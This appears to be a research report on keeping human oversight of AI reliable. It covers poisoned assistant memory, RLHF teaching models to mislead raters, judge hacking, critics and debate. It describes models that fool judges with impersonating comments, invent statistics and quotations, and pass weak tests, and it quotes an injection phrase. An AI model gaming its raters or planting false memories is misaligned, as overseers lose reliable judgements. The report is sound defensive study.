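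Automated filters have the same difficulty. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted ordinary false statements in an assistant's memory, such as that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when they had 20. A screening system that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in another test rejected none of the 360 planted statements. These made up only 1.2% of the memory, but cut the assistant's accuracy from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi argues that a better filter wouldn't help, because telling a false statement from a true one generally requires information that isn't in the text. The argument also applies to a person who reads only the memory entry.

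A filter that stops blatant entries leaves the human reviewer with the ones that are harder to spot. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six models as back-office assistants reading documents that contained planted claims. Some documents were blatant, with phrases like "Ignore the earlier setting", and others simply stated a new value. The five commercial models stored something from 12% of the blatant documents and 53% of the plain ones. The sixth, an open-weight model, stored everything. An organisation that tests its reviewers only with blatant entries will therefore overestimate how well they do on the entries that reach them.

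Companies already plant plausible statements in assistants' memories. Most of the prompts Microsoft found in emailed links were instructions to remember a business as a trusted or authoritative source, on subjects including health and finance. The most aggressive ones inserted whole sales descriptions. Microsoft advises people to delete entries they don't remember creating. But if ChatGPT writes 96% of its entries without being asked, people won't remember creating most of the legitimate ones either.

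The manager might see the false entry on the settings page and again in the reasons for several recommendations, and this repetition could make it start to feel true. This is the illusory truth effect, which also influenced professional moderators. If the manager then accepts the June recommendation, the assistant may store "User chose Supplier B", an accurate entry that seems to confirm the false one.

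People are not very good at remembering which ideas were theirs. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought up solutions to problems such as ocean plastic and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. About a week later, they claimed to recognise 27% of sentences they had never seen, and 39% when the sentence concerned a problem they had worked on. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, they correctly credited the chatbot only about 38% of the time. Preferences may be easier to remember than ideas like these, but a manager who has discussed Supplier B with the assistant could plausibly mistake its suggestion for their own opinion.

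No published study appears to have tested whether plausible false entries mislead the people who review an AI's memory. Existing user studies, such as *What should AI forget?* (2026) and *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), concern privacy and examine what people want an assistant to forget. In a simple experiment, researchers could mix true and false preferences, then show some reviewers the entries alone and others the entries with their sources.

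### A procedure for reviewing memory

The first step is to show each entry's source beside it. The reviewer should see the original sentence, its date and who wrote it, so that "User prefers Supplier B" appears next to a line from a paid article. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design that stores the source, a trust level and a history of rewrites with each memory. The evidence that this helps comes from tests on models, so any benefit to human reviewers is an inference. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, naming the source in the note's wording reduced improper actions only from 50.3% to 40.5%, but a separate, correct label reduced them to 5.8%, and both together to 2.7%. The models still acted on the user's own statements at least as often as before. Showing who made a claim doesn't establish whether it is true, so it wouldn't expose the invented audit.

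An AI's memory should store what the user said separately from what a document said, even when both concern the same subject. Motwani tested this with a simulated user. When the system merged the two kinds of entry, the user's own statements took on the "untrusted" label and later expired. Cautious models then asked again for details the user had already given, and keeping the entries separate solved this problem.

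Labels alone cut the success rate of planted entries to 1% or less with four models, but only to 15% and 67% with the other two. Motwani then added rules in the surrounding software that blocked any consequential action based on an untrusted entry until the user confirmed it. After that, a planted entry succeeded only when the simulated user approved it. The protection therefore again depended on a person, and Motwani didn't test it with real people.

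The user is the person to ask about a stored preference. An open question, such as "Do you have a preferred firm for chilled goods?", is probably safer than "You prefer Supplier B, is that right?", which supplies the answer and invites a quick yes. This advice is based on reasoning, with some indirect support from the memory experiment. The extra work seems manageable. In Motwani's workload, each outside fact needed one exchange with the user, after which the system remembered the answer. This came to about one request in seven. But the simulated user always knew the right answer, while a real user might look it up in the same misleading email.

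A fact stored in memory should be checked against a second source. When Kwon let three models compare a false memory of someone's access rights with a staff directory, they made no wrong decisions. Models that were told to distrust the memory but had nothing to compare it with referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. The directory was always right, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if the second source is also wrong.

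Entries should also have an expiry date. Kwon found that both memory tools updated an entry when a later part of the same conversation corrected it, but kept the old version if the change happened somewhere they had no access to. An expiry date limits how long an outdated or planted entry can do harm. Motwani's system deleted untrusted entries after 20 sessions, but this also removed some legitimate facts that the assistant later needed. No experiment in this report measures the benefit of expiry on its own, and the right period is a matter of judgement. For example, a claim that some company is a "trusted source" might expire after a month, and a preference the manager has confirmed might last a year.

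Removing a false entry takes some care, because it can stay in memory after the document it came from is withdrawn. In Motwani's tests without source records, 67% to 93% of the stored planted entries remained after the researcher withdrew their source documents. With source records, none remained. The test didn't measure how many good entries were removed along with the planted ones.

The reviewer should then confirm the removal worked by asking the assistant an ordinary question about the subject. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems with an outdated policy and its replacement. Two of the systems returned both policies and ranked the outdated one higher, and agents using those systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

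The last step is to recheck past decisions, though only reasoning supports it. Deleting the note in September doesn't affect a contract the manager signed in June. To find that contract, the organisation needs a log of which entries the assistant retrieved for each recommendation, and it has to start the log before anything goes wrong. The manager can then rerun the June comparison without the note and see whether Supplier B still comes first.

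## Use human judgement to supervise more capable AI

A manager who wrongly approves Supplier B's contract makes one bad purchase. If the assistant's developer also uses that approval to train the next version, the mistake can affect every purchase the new version advises on. Developers train on human approval because many tasks have no answer key. This depends on people recognising a good answer, which gets harder as the AI takes on work that its raters couldn't do themselves.

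### Training rewards whatever misleads raters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate an AI's answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. The developer then trains the AI to give answers that the reward model scores highly. An answer that only looks right to the raters earns the same reward as one that is right.

Consistent mistakes by raters do more damage than random ones, which roughly cancel out over thousands of ratings. If raters approve a recommendation slightly more often when it calls an audit "verified", training makes the AI use that word more often, whether or not anyone checked the audit.

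In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training. For the reading task, 35 people saw a long passage and the AI's argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers about the passage was correct. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program worked, and they could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

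| Task | Time limit | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model based on ratings of similar answers | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model based on general chatbot ratings | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised people's approval of the answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. In the first reading set-up, people's overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes both times, so they weren't careless. The trained models were better at inventing statistics and quotations, and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

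That last result occurred because the models learned to pass easy tests. In a pilot, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

Many researchers have cited this study as evidence that ordinary training teaches AI to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found what they call major bugs in the code, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. In the reading task, the software cut the stories so short that the model usually couldn't have known the answer, and the reward model wasn't given the story. The model could do little better than invent a plausible argument. When they corrected these problems in one of the three set-ups, training made the answers more accurate.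 The original study's first author replied that raters often lack the time to read a long source, so withholding it from the reward model was realistic.

The human results in the table still stand, because the critics didn't repeat that part of the experiment. They show that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained against a poorly informed judge, but they are weak evidence about how often normal training has this effect. The dispute also suggests that raters who can't see the source will reward whatever sounds well supported.

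### Judge hacking

Researchers now use the term "judge hacking" for when a model learns to exploit a judge's mistakes, whether the judge is a person or another model. Most recent experiments use AI judges on maths problems, where the researchers know the right answers and can see when the judge's approval and the model's accuracy diverge.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained very small models on school maths, with an AI judge's approval as the only reward. With one mid-sized judge, the share of answers it accepted rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With one of the smallest judges, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. The accepted answers looked like ordinary working. One added 5, 8 and 28 correctly at every step except the last, where it gave 31 instead of 41.

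A better judge limited the damage. The best judge in the main comparison accepted only a few more answers after training than before, and accuracy stayed level. Wang found that how much a judge was fooled depended more on its own skill than on how much more skilled it was than the model it judged, although 12 combinations of model and judge are too few to be sure.

Larger models do this too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models on harder maths, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback instead of human feedback.) The model soon began inserting comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its answers contained them 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words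 to 500 and became more superficial.

A person would probably notice an answer that pretends to be its own examiner, so these experiments don't show which tricks would work on human raters. They do show that a model learns to exploit a weakness only after happening upon it in training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used a judge designed to accept any answer that wasn't in the required format. One model began exploiting this after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another model, which produced only five of them in 76,800 attempts, never learned the trick.

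Language models are trained on a lot of advertising, advocacy and sales writing, so they are likely to pick up techniques that work on people. An outsider can also supply examples of these techniques. If many brochures in the training material contain invented audits, and raters approve recommendations that repeat them, the assistant learns to repeat such claims even if Supplier B never interferes with the training process.

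### AI critics

A developer could give raters an AI critic, which reads another AI's answer and points out what may be wrong with it. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), research from 2022 and 2024 found that such critiques help people find flaws in summaries and in code written by AI, but that critics sometimes invent flaws.

Their own study, from May 2026, used AI judges to test whether a critic helps a weaker judge produce more accurate labels for training a stronger model. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its solution, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In half of the comparison, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution before the judge decided.

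The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. False acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. For training, reducing false acceptances is more useful than reducing false rejections, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed work is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement.

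In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judge also checked the solutions much less often once a critic had commented, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise. People might well do the same. Elasky and colleagues advise relying on a critic only after testing whether it spots errors better than the judge and whether the judge checks what it says. These conditions are only a reasonable hypothesis, because there were just five pairs and the three successful ones were also the most capable.

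Training a critic model to win can make its false alarms worse. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic whenever the judge rejected the other model's solution. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct work. It objected to trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Against a weakened judge, it made up quotations and falsely claimed that the other model had misread the question.

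The critic still did more good than harm. Without it, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined as the model learned to fool the judge. With it, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. A model trained on the right answers peaked at 77.3%. But the critic helped only because the researchers limited its critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every time, so the judge's verdict depended little on the solution. The limit also has a drawback, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

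The burden of false alarms on a human reviewer depends on how rare real problems are. Suppose the purchasing department receives 1,000 recommendations a year, of which 20 are bad. A critic that objects to 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the sound ones raises 16 justified objections and 98 unjustified ones. Only one objection in seven is worth acting on, and a manager who has dismissed the last ten may dismiss the next without reading it. If each objection cited a page, the manager could check it in a few seconds. An organisation should therefore record how long objections take to check as well as how many are right.

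### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge, while in consultancy one AI argues for a single answer and the judge can usually question it. The assistant that recommends Supplier B is in effect a consultant. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, using people as judges. The questions covered topics in science and technology that few people know well, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Each person chose between two statements, either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned one copy as a consultant,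 and then chose again.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 out of 100 | 57 and 73 out of 100 |

About a fifth of the people in each group corrected a mistake, but 18 of 80 people gave up a correct answer after consultancy, compared with only four of 92 after debate. An opponent seems to help mainly by protecting people who were already right. Consultancy raised people's confidence the most without making them more accurate.

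The result is encouraging, but 57.6% isn't much better than guessing. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The final scores differ by about 9 points, which is within the margin of error of roughly 15 points for groups this small. People who began with a false belief about the general topic improved the most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

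The design also makes consultancy look worse. Carro and colleagues assigned the consultant each statement in turn, so it argued for the false one about half the time, and a person who always believed it would score around 50%. Most real assistants are right more often than that. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by letting each model defend the answer it had reached. For outside manipulation, however, a consultant that argues fluently for a false claim is a fair model of the assistant after it has read Supplier B's brochure.

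Debate helped AI judges less consistently. When Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI models without first instructing them to hold any particular belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Several other models' accuracy hardly changed. One likely reason is that these models could already answer many of the questions, while the people couldn't. This fits earlier experiments, in which debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge hadn't seen.

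This seems to conflict with the Gemini experiment, where an AI judge benefited from a critic, but that benefit emerged during training, as the judge without a critic became easier to fool. Carro's debaters received no such training. Carro's study therefore tested whether debate helps a judge today, while the Gemini experiment tested whether it keeps a judge useful as a model learns to exploit that judge. No result here shows that debate protects human judges against debaters trained to win their votes, which is the case that matters most for supervising stronger systems.

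### Juries, and errors that everyone shares

Debate works if the truth is easier to defend before the judge than a falsehood. On some questions, the judge has a consistent bias that makes the falsehood easier to defend. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) argues that debaters can steer the argument towards such questions. A debater can then win with a falsehood even if its opponent would win on other questions.

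Voudouris proposes juries of several human judges as a partial remedy. Suppose that three jurors decide separately and that each is wrong with probability p. The majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong or all three are, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If three jurors each err independently 30% of the time, their majority is wrong 21.6% of the time (0.189 + 0.027), so the jury does better than any one juror. But on a question where each juror is wrong 70% of the time, the majority is wrong 78.4% of the time. A larger jury widens the gap between the majority and a single juror in both cases. With nine jurors, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time on the first question and about 90% on the second.

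An average error rate can hide this. If 80% of questions are of the first kind and 20% of the second, a single juror is wrong 38% of the time and a jury of three is wrong 33% of the time. The jury does better on average, but if a debater learns to steer every dispute to the second kind of question, the jury's error rate rises to 78.4%. The covariance formula describes the same problem for an AI and its reviewer.

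Combining votes did help in the human experiment. Carro and colleagues grouped judges who had read the same debate into 72 juries of three and counted their votes afterwards. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

Discussion made some AI juries less accurate. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. With seven jurors from different models, discussion raised it from 58.3% to 64.3%. The jurors in the mixed juries were also told to adopt different personas, so the mix of models may not fully explain the improvement. Still, the result is consistent with the argument that adding jurors with different weaknesses helps more than adding jurors with the same ones.

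UK AISI has proposed a way to handle human mistakes that nobody can locate. It assumes that people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly. In a debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may overwrite the human judge's answers to at most a share ε of all questions. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up whichever answers Bob overwrites.

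The manager could apply the same idea informally by asking whether Supplier B would still come first if any single judgement behind the recommendation were wrong. A recommendation that depends on the audit alone fails this test, while one that also rests on price, fleet size and the company's experience with the supplier might pass.

Deciding which questions to count is difficult. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of 100,000 ordinary questions, or 1,000 in all. A debate may depend on only 50 questions, and skilled debaters could arrange for all 50 to be among the 1,000. People would then be wrong on every question that mattered to the debate, despite being right 99% of the time overall. Bob could also overwrite all 50 answers, which would let him defeat true claims as easily as false ones. Counting only the questions that debates actually lead to would avoid some of this problem, but somebody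 would have to estimate how often people get those questions wrong. UK AISI suggests having larger teams of experts spend longer on a sample. The alternative is to raise ε until debates stop producing useful answers and then lower it slightly, but this bases the limit on convenience rather than safety.

### When both debaters read the same brochure

These proposals mostly concern an AI that misleads its judge. If an outsider manipulates the debaters, it may be that neither knows the truth. None of the experiments above included a false document planted in material that both sides relied on, so what follows is inference.

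Suppose one AI argues for Supplier B and another for Supplier A, and both have read the brochure with the invented audit. Debate has some advantage over consultancy here, because the second AI is arguing against the first and so has a reason to look for weaknesses in its case. It might notice that the brochure doesn't name the auditor.

But it might also accept the audit and argue that Supplier A is cheaper. The debate would then look thorough, with strong points on both sides, and the manager would see the audit as the one thing nobody disputed. That could be worse than reading a single recommendation, because people usually treat agreement between opponents as evidence. A critic that accepted the audit would create the same risk, and a warden that stayed silent would create a similar one.

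Forcing the opponent to attack the audit wouldn't solve the problem. The Gemini critic's behaviour suggests that an AI rewarded for winning will question a genuine audit as readily as a false one. The manager would learn from the challenge that the claim is open to doubt, but not whether it is false.

A hidden instruction in the brochure could also redirect both debaters at once, just as it could redirect both an assistant and its warden. The debaters in Carro's experiment were copies of the same model, which would increase this risk.

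Researchers could test this by adapting the four-way comparison of hostile and clean brochures. Both debaters would read the hostile version in one condition, only one would in another, and neither would in a third. The researchers would record how often a debater challenges the audit and how often the human judge picks Supplier B. They would also need brochures with genuine audits, to see whether debaters challenge those just as often. If so, a challenge is no evidence that an audit is false.

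### Compare the remedies

**Giving the debaters different sources is the most direct way to deal with a planted document.** One debater could work only from the four firms' documents, while the other could also consult the auditor's client list and delivery records kept by customers. This also fits the evidence that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. As with any outside check, Supplier B must not control the additional sources.

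**Tests with known answers can reveal judge hacking while it is happening.** In the maths experiments, approval rose while accuracy stayed level or fell, but the researchers could see this only because they had the right answers. A developer can do the same by keeping a set of purchases in which its own staff planted the false claims. If raters approve a growing share of the assistant's recommendations on these purchases but no more of them are correct, training is teaching the assistant to persuade raters. Like other seeded tests, this covers only known tricks, and the developer has to keep the set out of training. Reading a few ordinary answers is a poor substitute because, as Wen and colleagues point out, developers can be misled in the same way as raters.

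**Some checks don't depend on how convincing an answer looks.** *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes accepting an AI's claim only after it passes checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim. In the paper's example, an organiser doubts an AI's statement that a conference schedule has no conflicts, so the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. The AI's eloquence makes no difference because the AI can't predict which requirements the organiser will pick.

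The manager could check the 99% delivery record in the same way, by choosing 30 past deliveries at random and asking the customers whether they arrived on time. If 10% of deliveries were really late, the chance of finding no late ones would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. However, if the manager rejected any firm with a late delivery in the sample, a firm that really delivers 99% on time would have a 26% chance of being rejected. Zhang and colleagues describe the general trade-off, in which each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but also makes a true one more likely to fail.

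Random checks work well when a claim is false in many places, but they often miss a single false detail. A manager who checks 30 of 200 statements has only a 15% chance of picking the one that matters. The list of deliveries must also be complete, or Supplier B could leave out its bad months. Zhang and colleagues allow for people making mistakes while checking, but have tested the approach only in simulations between AI models.

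Inspecting an AI's internal activity would also avoid relying on impressions, but the evidence from 2024 is discouraging. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. The detector did little better than chance on their own models, which had become misleading without anyone intending it.

**Abstaining when judges disagree or feel unsure helps with ordinary difficulty.** In Carro and colleagues' experiments, 61.3% of people who had read a debate chose correctly, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident afterwards. Raising the threshold to 85% would keep only 27.6% of the judgements, and these were hardly more accurate. Confidence after hearing from a single consultant is probably a worse guide, because it rose without any gain in accuracy.

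Disagreement between jurors is another reason to abstain. In the earlier example, if three jurors are each wrong 30% of the time and a verdict counts only when they all agree, they reach a verdict on 37% of questions, and 7% of those verdicts are wrong. On questions where each juror is wrong 70% of the time, 93% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong, but the votes alone don't reveal this because the jurors still agree 37% of the time.

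In training, abstaining would mean giving an answer no reward either way. This would avoid rewarding the assistant for splitting the jury, but here it would discard 63% of the ratings and keep the unanimous mistakes. To remove those mistakes too, a developer has to check some unanimous approvals against an outside source, starting with those based on a single document.
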